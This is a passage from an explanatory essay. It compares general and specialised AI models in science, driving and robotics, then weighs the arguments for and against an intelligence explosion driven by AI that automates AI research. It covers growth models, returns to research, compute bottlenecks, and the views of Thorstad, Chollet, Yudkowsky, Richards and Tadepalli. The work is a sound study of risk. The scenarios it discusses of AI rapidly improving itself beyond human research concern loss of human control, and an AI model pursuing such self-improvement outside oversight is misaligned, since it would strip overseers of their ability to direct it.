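OpenAI's models remain weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, the task AlphaFold was built for. So Goldfeder and colleagues' example still holds if "folding proteins" means predicting how they fold, but it already looks doubtful if it means designing them.

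Where GPT-6 falls short of a specialised model, the result shows regret but not necessarily a trade-off. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold has an architecture made for the task and learned from a large collection of known structures. GPT-6 might do no better if it were trained without law and poetry, and OpenAI hasn't reported training such a version. Specialised biology models are also becoming broader. *AMix-2* (2026) presents a model that handles both text and protein sequences, so it can answer biological questions and design proteins, which usually requires separate models.

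### Physics and mathematics

In theoretical physics, the comparison is between a general model and human specialists. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but the researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. GPT-6 Astra, a general model working through OpenAI's programming tool Codex, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of under $3 each.

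One problem was to calculate a property of a black hole in four dimensions, when the nearest published calculation was for five. Solving it meant adapting the old equations and then writing a program to handle the points where they break down. Someone who had helped write the earlier paper needed about a day, even with the original calculations available. Before AI agents, other experts would have needed several days.

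There is little sign in physics that general models lose to specialised ones, at least on calculations with a definite answer. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists also have to build theories and decide which questions are worth asking, and that no AI agent has yet made a notable breakthrough in the field. Generality isn't an obvious explanation for this, since no specialised physics AI has made one either.

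Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents, which they define as language models with access to tools, have solved open mathematical problems. These include the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered million-dollar prizes in 2000. The agents weren't built for a single branch of mathematics, and some of the people who prompted them had no formal mathematical expertise.

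In 2024, Google DeepMind used systems built for proofs and geometry to reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, a version of Gemini, its general model, reached the gold standard. Like the experts in *To Mix or To Merge*, this version was a general model given extra training, in this case on mathematical reasoning.

### Storms, cars and robots

Specialised models still outperform general ones where the data consists of measurements rather than text. Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from a global reconstruction of past weather and records of nearly 5,000 storms. It predicts a storm's path and strength but can't do unrelated tasks such as drafting a contract. A chatbot can answer a question about an approaching hurricane better by looking up a forecast from a model like this than by producing its own.

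Even so, the hurricane model is more general than some competing systems. A storm's path depends on air currents across a whole ocean, while its strength depends on turbulence near its centre. Conventional physics-based models have difficulty predicting both well, because simulating the entire globe in fine detail takes too much computing power. Google DeepMind built one model for both tasks, using a different method that largely removed this trade-off.

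The software that drives Waymo's robotaxis is also specialised. In 2024, however, Waymo's researchers built an experimental driving model called EMMA on top of Gemini. They trained it to plan a route, detect objects and map the road, and it did better at all three than separate models trained on one task each. But EMMA could take in only a few camera frames at a time, couldn't use laser or radar measurements, and needed a lot of computation. These are serious drawbacks in a car, which must react within a fraction of a second.

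In robotics, whether a general model loses to specialised ones has depended partly on its size. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project pooled data from 22 kinds of robot. A small model trained on all of it did much better than laboratories' own models where the laboratories had little data, but worse than the same design trained only on local data where they had plenty. A far larger model trained on the pool roughly matched or beat the local ones.

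Systems that succeed in these experiments are not yet ready for everyday use. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, conclude that research has shown what robots and automated laboratories can do under controlled conditions, but not that they can work reliably without supervision in the open world. This applies to both specialised and general robots.

### What counts as one system?

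In the protein work, GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, but other models supplied the sequences and selected the candidates. A general system designed the proteins only if we count all of these models as one system, because GPT-6.2 itself did only part of the work.

Zhu and Cai propose that the thing to assess is a configured system with four parts, which they write as

S = (M, H, E, U).

M is the model, and H is the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. E is the environment it acts in, and U is the person or institution that delegates the work. In research on coding agents, a better-designed set of commands improved the results while the model's settings stayed the same. A score therefore depends on all four together, and crediting the model alone can be misleading.

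Whether to count outside tools as part of the system depends on the question. A hospital that wants a correct diagnosis can count them, just as it accepts a doctor's diagnosis that relies on a blood test. Someone who wants to know whether one set of learned settings can hold every skill has to exclude them. Goldfeder and colleagues make their argument about those settings, but they also recommend combining specialists into larger systems. A general model that calls specialist programs is already close to that.

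We can measure how much a system depends on its tools by taking them away. Chandra and colleagues removed one kind of tool when they reran their physics problems without internet access. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 98% to 92%, or three problems out of 50, so the model already had most of the knowledge it needed. The protein work is harder to judge this way. GPT-6.2 can both design protein shapes and write sequences. In a second laboratory test, 凤凰网 reports, it redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that attach to a target, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. But OpenAI's models still relied on specialised ones to screen candidates, so the results don't show how well OpenAI's models would do alone.

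It also matters who made the tool. When GPT-6.2 writes a program to explore protein shapes, the skill is its own, just as a carpenter's skill includes making a jig. The specialised models that chose the candidates contain knowledge that their developers put there, and the general model would have had to work without them if they had never been built.

### Worse answers or a bigger bill?

Tools can turn a loss of quality into a loss of money. Suppose a specialist program gets 90% of questions in its domain right, and a general model gets 70% right by itself. If the general model passes 95% of these questions to the specialist, whatever their difficulty, the combined system gets 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 70 = 89% right. Its regret is one point instead of twenty. In general,

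regret = (share of questions it fails to pass on) × (gap between specialist and generalist).

When a general model passes questions to a specialist, the user pays for both systems but gets answers nearly as good as the specialist's. The remaining gap depends on whether the general model passes on the right questions.

A specialised model can be worth using just because it is cheaper. Suppose a post office sorts ten million letters a day, and reading each address costs a tenth of a penny with a general model and a thousandth of a penny with a small specialist. The general model would cost £10,000 a day and the specialist £100, so the post office should buy the specialist even if both make the same mistakes. But $3 for a physics calculation is trivial beside the cost of a day of an expert's time, and few laboratories would train a special model to save part of that $3.

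Training one general model can take less computing power than training several specialised ones. The mixed model in *To Mix or To Merge* took less processor time to train than the five experts, and its owner has only one model to maintain. Combining several AI agents can also be wasteful. Zhu and Cai cite studies suggesting that some of the reported gains from teams of agents come from using more computing power rather than from dividing the work well.

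Calling a specialist model can't prevent every loss of quality. There may be no specialist to call, as with the deeper parts of theoretical physics, or the general model may fail to detect that it needs one. Sometimes there is also no time to call one, as when a self-driving car approaches a child in the road, so the car's own system must have the skill.

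## How could AI that improves AI cause an intelligence explosion?

A general model can do worse than specialists in many domains and still be good enough at AI research to help build its successor. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Awret's *Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject quotes his next line, that this machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

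Better machines don't guarantee an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on an ability test, its successor 110, and the next two 115 and 117.5, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine builds a better one, but none reaches 120. Or each machine might score twice as high as the last but take thirty years to build. Good's machine is also skilled at designing machines by definition, and real systems may not be. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI system can become more capable without getting any better at producing further improvements. To conclude from Good's argument that an explosion would follow, we need to know how much each system adds and how long it takes.

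### The growth model

Most attempts to put numbers on the argument borrow a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how researchers apply it to AI. In a slightly rearranged form, it is

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β.

A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

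The exponent λ (lambda) represents duplication of effort. Suppose a team of botanists is cataloguing the plants on an island. Twice as many botanists won't find twice as many new plants, because some will search the same valleys. If λ is 0.8, doubling the team makes the catalogue grow 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) represents ideas getting harder to find. The botanists list the common plants first, then have to hunt for rare ones. If β is 0.5 and the team stays the same size, doubling the length of the catalogue divides its percentage growth rate by 2^0.5 = 1.41.

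With a fixed number of researchers, growth in this model gets slower and slower. In Jones's account, technology has kept growing steadily because the population has grown too. AI could replace population growth as the source of new researchers. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power C, then doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. Labour becomes C × A, and the equation becomes

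growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β).

Each doubling of efficiency now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because of the extra labour, and divides it by 2^β because the problems get harder. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, growth speeds up by a factor of 1.74 / 1.41 = 1.23 with each doubling. If β were 1 instead, the factor would be 1.74 / 2 = 0.87, and growth would slow down. So progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

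Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Doubling cumulative research effort doubles the software's efficiency r times, so an r of 2 means efficiency quadruples. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), every 1% added to cumulative research, after allowing for duplication, raises the growth rate by r − 1 per cent, or 0.6% if r is 1.6. The paper adds that the human-only share, the fraction of AI research that AI can't yet do, can hold progress back if it shrinks too slowly.

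If r is below 1, AI would still make AI more efficient, and full automation might still bring a large one-off jump in speed. But each later doubling of efficiency would take longer than the last.

The model also leaves out growth in intelligence itself, which Good cared about. Ord notes that it describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, because greater efficiency only means more copies of equally clever researchers. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI make the same point in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), remarking that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world. Ord treats the model as a lower limit, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors cleverer whenever that was more productive.

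### Can growth reach infinity?

If r is above 1, the equation implies that efficiency doubles faster and faster until it becomes infinite at a definite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally, but he thinks it is worth asking what it would take. That depends on generation time, the time from one AI system to the improved successor it helps to build.

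Suppose first that efficiency doubles every six months. After five years it has doubled ten times, to 1,024 times its starting level. This is ordinary exponential growth, and efficiency stays finite at every date.

Now suppose the first generation takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on. The total time approaches 24 months but never passes it, so infinitely many generations fit into two years. The tenth takes about 17 hours and the twentieth about a minute. Solomonoff described a case like this in 1985. In his version, computers double in speed after two years, the AI researchers running on them need only one year for the next doubling, and after four years the speed is infinite.

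Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity, contrary to what much of the earlier work on AI assumed. Suppose each generation takes six months and squares the efficiency of the last, starting from 2. Efficiency rises to 4, 16, 256, then 65,536, and passes four billion after two and a half years. This outpaces every exponential, but only ten generations fit into five years, and ten finite steps can't add up to infinity. The same is true whenever generations have a minimum length, however short.

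For a singularity, generation times must also shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. If the nth generation takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), a thousand generations take about seven and a half years, but the total grows without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many have happened. If the total is finite, a gain of a single point per generation is enough, because the points add up without limit. In Ord's analysis, a singularity therefore depends much more on shortening the generations than on increasing the gain from each one.

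Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but this software is a small part of what makes a model good, and the gains from improving it would soon run out. Designing a better training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. He considers it plausible that progress would accelerate as machines took over from people, settle into much faster exponential growth once generation times reached their minimum, and eventually level off.

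Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar limit with a different model. He borrows an idea from the study of epidemics and asks how much further improvement each improvement leads to. The effect grows from cycle to cycle if that number is more than one and fades if it is less than one. If each improvement leads to 1.5 more six months later, the effect can't grow more than 1.5-fold every six months, however much a company spends, unless the company shortens the cycle.

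Burtsev also shows that companies can cross the threshold together when none of them has crossed it alone. If each improvement at one company leads to 0.7 of an improvement there and 0.5 at a rival, and the rival's improvements have the same effects in return, the total is 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1. In his simulations, going from human-level AI to a far more capable system takes 72 years with no feedback, about 12 with weak feedback, and less than six months with strong feedback. He chose these strengths to illustrate the range, since nobody has measured them.

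AI progress could be very fast even without a singularity. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. He also warns that we can't tell which kind of growth is under way by watching the growth rate. If some measure of AI rose by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than any exponential, but it would never reach infinity if that pattern continued.

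Some measures of AI progress could become infinite without the AI becoming much more capable. Suppose a program that reads invoices makes a mistake once an hour, then once a week, then never. Its average time between mistakes has become infinite, but its accuracy has only risen to 100%, and it still can't do anything else.

### Estimates of r

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the most prominent recent case for taking an explosion seriously. Chan and Winter's co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper relies on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r for three fields of AI research: computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and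 1.9.

Chan and colleagues average the estimates of the two exponents and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, the growth rate would rise by 31% with each doubling of efficiency, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. The first would take about 4.5 months at the current pace, the second 3.4 months, and the ninth about two weeks. All nine would take about 17 months, and by then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

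If the same series continued forever, efficiency would become infinite after about 19 months, only two months later. The model must therefore stop working at some point, and Ord's minimum generation time is one reason it might stop early.

The value of 1.40 for λ is also strange. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research, although λ is supposed to represent the effort lost to duplicated work. If we set λ to 1 and keep r the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but two pairs of exponents with the same r can give quite different speeds.

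The estimates of r are very uncertain. The 90% ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last, for language models, is entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. Language models, for example, use a technique inspired by work on computer vision. If efficiency doubled six times while the number of papers doubled four times, the estimate of r would be 1.5, but the true value would be 2 if research effort had doubled only three times.

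Another problem has the opposite effect. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period the data covers, and some improvements help much only at a large scale. The transformer, the design used in today's language models, is much better than older designs in large training runs but only slightly better in small ones. Chan and colleagues accept that r would therefore be lower if computing power stopped growing, but note that most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make the true figure higher.

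### How much of the research AI already does

The model assumes that AI does all the research, which isn't yet true. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems' share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

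The 26% figure is a company's measurement of its own work, and it doesn't show how much faster the research went, because the tasks AI takes over first may not be the ones that were slowing it down. But the speed of the change matters more here than the level, because it suggests that full automation may not be far off. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains aren't yet large enough for progress to keep accelerating on its own, but that newer systems are probably approaching that point. They also note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete.

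If AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, it could do the work of a very large number of them. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. Leading AI companies employ only thousands. Economists developed the growth model for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year, and they have not tested it on sudden increases anywhere near this large.

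### Computing power for experiments

AI systems that do AI research need computers to test their ideas as well as to think of them. The need for computers to run tests may be the most serious obstacle to an intelligence explosion, because the calculation of a tenfold speed-up leaves it out.

Suppose research effort depends on both computing power for experiments, K, and labour, L, in the proportions

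research effort = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3).

If computing power (K) stays fixed, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort only tenfold. Ho and Whitfill gave computing power a weight of about two thirds because they guess that AI laboratories spend about two thirds of their research money on it. With this formula, progress accelerates only if a third of r exceeds 1. Estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 give values of 0.4 to 0.6, so progress would slow down after automation. The choice of formula therefore matters more than the uncertainty in r.

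Other formulas limit how fast software progress can become. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers one in which labour and computing power are somewhat harder to substitute for each other. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would then make software progress only about 30 times as fast. This limit would rule out a singularity, but a year's progress would take about twelve days at that speed.

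In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their two models gave conflicting results. Chan and colleagues interpret this evidence to mean that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because it would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor.

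The dispute is therefore about whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. AI researchers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might learn to do this better, but some ideas may need testing at close to full size. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers random amounts of computing power and comparing how many useful ideas they find. They concede that few organisations have enough computing power to test an idea at the largest scale.

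### Data and slow processes

Training also needs data, and Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers have partly got round this in mathematics and programming by letting models attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an AI agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result, but it suits biology less well because cell cultures still take just as long to grow.

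Some steps in AI research also take a long time however many researchers there are. The longest training runs now last three months or more, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Ho and Whitfill note that the growth model has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that a large enough team would make unlimited progress in five minutes.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms could progressively shorten training runs and experiments, since past improvements have made both more efficient. This is possible, but the developer has to choose how to use each gain. If a new method doubles training efficiency, she can train an equally good model in six weeks instead of three months, or spend the full three months on a better one. If she used every gain to save time, her models would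 not become more capable. Developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it from the start, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad made the fullest case against the growth assumptions before most of this evidence appeared. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he examines the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts for the sake of argument that machines could match human intelligence, but doubts that rapid growth would continue long enough afterwards to produce that gap.

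Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often stops. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to world population growth that implied an infinite population by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100. Ord agrees that such curves must eventually fail, but he argues that a curve can still accurately describe a long stretch of growth before it does.

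Thorstad's next objection is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than forty new medicines approved in America for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they got less than one. The productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept chips improving at the same rate only by spending far more on research. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* likewise treats falling research productivity as a serious problem for forecasts of explosive growth.

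But the growth model already includes this effect. Any β above zero means that each percentage gain needs more work than the last, but progress can still accelerate if the supply of AI labour grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad is right that examples from other fields give a reason for caution, but they can't show whether r is above 1 for AI software, because the drug industry has never had a product that could do its research.

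Bottlenecks are harder to dismiss. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Engineers also can't keep shrinking the parts of modern chips for long, because those parts are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. A software explosion wouldn't depend on better chips, at least at first, but Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its own limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

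Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and other tasks.

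Ord's paper has a good answer to the chess example. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning and 800 means a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds, and neither scale is more correct. The ratings therefore can't show whether intelligence grows slowly or quickly, and Thorstad is entitled to ask his opponents which scale they mean.

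Thorstad's most convincing arguments are his replies to other philosophers. David Chalmers claimed that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more able than an average person, designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the very start of the field, when the easy discoveries remained to be made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability are different.

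Philosophers have also defended the hypothesis since then. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author argue that a weak version of it is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also offer evidence and a mathematical model for the strong version. The talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but maintains that self-improvement could still quickly change AI's abilities in ways that matter for safety.

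Thorstad and Chan's group may disagree less than it seems. Thorstad argues against the claim that growth will continue until machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. An intelligence explosion that compresses years of progress into months could last a year or two, hit a bottleneck and stop well short of that. His objections make the larger claim look doubtful, but most of them don't rule out the smaller one.

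### What AI researchers think

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

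Many were less sure that the result would be explosive, and sixteen gave technical reasons for scepticism. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible constraint, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the few ideas that will matter. Two others thought that AI would easily produce ideas but struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

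Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One company researcher said the views differed because people inside the laboratories had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. Some academics admitted that raising the subject at a university could make them look like cranks.

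The interviews can't show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and only 25 agreed, several of whom they had found through papers on this subject. The interviews also took place before the rise in automated work at Anthropic in 2026, so some interviewees may have changed their minds since.

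## Does an intelligence explosion need a system that is good at everything?

The estimates of r describe what would happen once AI does all of AI research. According to the argument from limits, progress would stall before it could explode. The dispute is over whether progress must stall because no system is good at everything.

### Chollet's argument from situations

François Chollet made the best-known version of this argument in his 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes it point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

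Chollet argues from the no-free-lunch theorem that intelligence is always specialised, so human intelligence is suited to being human just as an octopus's is suited to being an octopus. He doubts that a newborn human brain would last more than a few days in an octopus's body, because it comes with assumptions about hands, a mouth and a moving head. He also notes that children who grow up in the wild don't acquire language even after they return to other people. He concludes that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, so improving the brain alone achieves little.

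Chollet next argues that if brains mattered most, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone else found impossible, and might take over the world. They don't, so he thinks their surroundings hold them back. He also argues that nobody could build a superhuman AI alone, and that a whole civilisation will do it. He expects the resulting AI to be one more contributor to that civilisation, no more able than any of us to build something more intelligent than itself.

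In AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing", but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. He therefore expects AI to progress at a roughly steady pace, as he thinks science has.

Chollet has since added that there is a limit to how intelligent anything can be. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes a post in which Chollet compares increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder", so that further improvements eventually become marginal. Towell considers this mostly wrong. Even if it is right, it doesn't rule out an explosion in the amount of AI labour, because a system that can't be made more intelligent can still be copied many times.

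### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answers the point about specialisation with some rules for predicting coin tosses. The first rule always gives heads a 73% chance. The second, which Laplace made famous, starts with no opinion and learns from the tosses. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a chance of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

If a coin lands heads 73% of the time, the second rule, Laplace's, does nearly as well as the first after a couple of hundred tosses. If it lands heads 7% of the time, only the second rule learns this. A person is more general than either, since she would notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, while Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-in-three chance of heads. These predictors perform equally well on average across all possible sequences, but in a world with patterns some are clearly more general than others. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson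 was also annoyed by Chollet's use of the theorem, which he considers trivial.

A learner can be specialised by following a fixed rule that evidence cannot change, or by starting with a bias that evidence can correct. Suppose a learner that updates after each toss starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, and so gives heads a 73% chance. If the coin actually lands heads 7% of the time, the learner's estimate will be about 13% after 1,000 tosses and below 8% after 10,000. A bias like this slows learning but doesn't prevent it. Yudkowsky accepts that the part of the brain that controls movement may be more like the fixed rule, but he expects that people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, just as they learn to fly aeroplanes.

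He argues that Chollet is too quick to conclude that, because a learner needs some experience, it needs so much that progress will be slow. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. As for exceptional people, he replies that all human brains have nearly the same size and design, and that we can't infer what people can do from the fact that even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

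AlphaGo Zero is a favourable example, though. The rules of Go never change, and a computer can easily play millions of games and determine the winner of each with certainty. Yudkowsky sees no sharp distinction between Go and the problems that people solve in general, but the difficulty of getting feedback is an important difference.

Chollet's evidence has problems too. He wrote that mathematics was not advancing much faster than in 1920, but AI systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades. He also claimed that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice, but Yudkowsky points out that the world economy has done so, which refutes the general claim. However, the economy grows by only a few per cent a year, which is too slow to count as an explosion.

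Yudkowsky and Chollet come closest to agreeing about bottlenecks. Yudkowsky imagines running AI researchers' brains a thousand times faster without letting them do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that AI progress might speed up only 50-fold, so he accepts that other parts of the process would waste most of the gain, but a 50-fold speedup would still be an explosion. Chollet expects the slow parts to set the pace, while Yudkowsky expects clever agents to find ways around them.

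### Would a better programmer be better at anything else?

Blake Richards, who works on AI and neuroscience at McGill University, disputes a different step. In an interview quoted in *Blake Richards on why he is skeptical of existential risk*, he cites the same theorem more carefully than Chollet does. He says that the theorem covers "really bizarre stuff" that nobody needs AI to do, and that no proof rules out a system good at all the tasks we might want. The discussion under *Response to Blake Richards* accepts that he avoids the usual mistake.

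Richards objects that an AI that writes excellent code may be bad at other things, and if it builds an AI that is even better at code, that one may be too. He expects AI to keep helping people build better AI, but doesn't expect each new version to be "just smarter across the board". As evidence, he cites DeepMind's Gato, a model trained on many kinds of task. He says Gato still gained more from training within a domain than from training across all of them.

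One commenter mostly agrees with this but argues that an explosion could still happen, because the workers in the feedback loop don't have to be good at medicine or law. They need to have ideas that increase AI output, which supplies more workers, who have more ideas.

Richards also accepts that his programming AI could build "other AI that might be good at other things". This weakens his objection considerably. Programmers write chess engines that beat them, and an AI that does AI research could likewise build a system that is better than itself at diagnosis, if it had a reliable way to tell which of two candidate systems diagnoses better.

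Richards says he would change his mind if larger models stopped behaving strangely however hard people probed them, but that may be the wrong test. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even the most capable AI systems will probably fail some seemingly obvious tasks, and that such errors don't by themselves show a lack of general intelligence. The paper also argues that excellent results on one type of task don't show that a system is good at others, which supports Richards's caution about programmers.

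### Research that never becomes fully automatic

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, provides numbers that help assess Chollet's bottlenecks. In his model, the share of AI research that only humans can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so no AI in the model can do everything, even within AI research.

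The usual growth model counts only the amount of research labour, so it implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks and measures AI progress by capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work each unit of computing power does on those tasks. Improvement at a task AI can already do counts as efficiency.

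A shortage of one kind of work limits total output, and a number called σ (sigma) measures how far extra work of another kind can compensate. If σ is 0, it can't compensate at all, just as extra flour doesn't help a baker who has run out of eggs. Compensation gets easier as σ rises towards 1. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of how AI could automate the economy.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, one on each of 100 equally important tasks, and AI takes over 50 of the tasks. The researchers move to the other 50, so each of those now has two people. This would double the laboratory's output if AI only kept pace on its own tasks. With unlimited computing power, AI could do unlimited work on its tasks, which would partly compensate for the limited human work and multiply output by about three more, to roughly six times the original.

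In general, the most that the laboratory can produce is

original output / (human-only share)^(1/(1 − σ)).

The table gives this ceiling as a multiple of what people could produce alone, for Tadepalli's value of σ and for both ends of the range he considers.

| Tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 | 59 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 | 760,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 130,000 | 580 billion |

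Chollet is right that the tasks left to humans limit overall progress, since the ceiling is finite at each level of partial automation. But the ceiling rises steeply as the share of those tasks shrinks. With σ at 0.61, going from 90% to 99% automation raises it about 370-fold. An explosion therefore doesn't require AI to do every task, as long as the share it can't do keeps shrinking fast enough. The exact ceilings are unreliable because nobody has measured σ for AI research.

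### The two conditions for an explosion

A laboratory with a limited number of computers may never get near its ceiling. Suppose its computers supply nine times as much labour as its 100 researchers. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, total output is ten times what the researchers could produce alone. Output is the same when AI can do 99%, because the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. To produce more, the laboratory needs AI that gets more work out of each computer. But if AI can do only half the tasks, even unlimited efficiency can't raise output beyond six times the original.

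In this model, an explosion therefore requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double both the ceiling and the AI labour that a fixed stock of computers supplies, and rapid progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other.

Tadepalli estimates that doubling research effort produces 1.07 doublings of efficiency, which barely meets the first condition. It also produces 3.45 doublings of the ceiling, an 11-fold rise, which easily meets the second. For the second estimate, he uses the evaluation group METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete half the time, based on the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of task length automates about 60% of the remaining human work, and he attributes a little under half of the growth in length to better software.

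He then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence, which is too noisy to support a precise probability.

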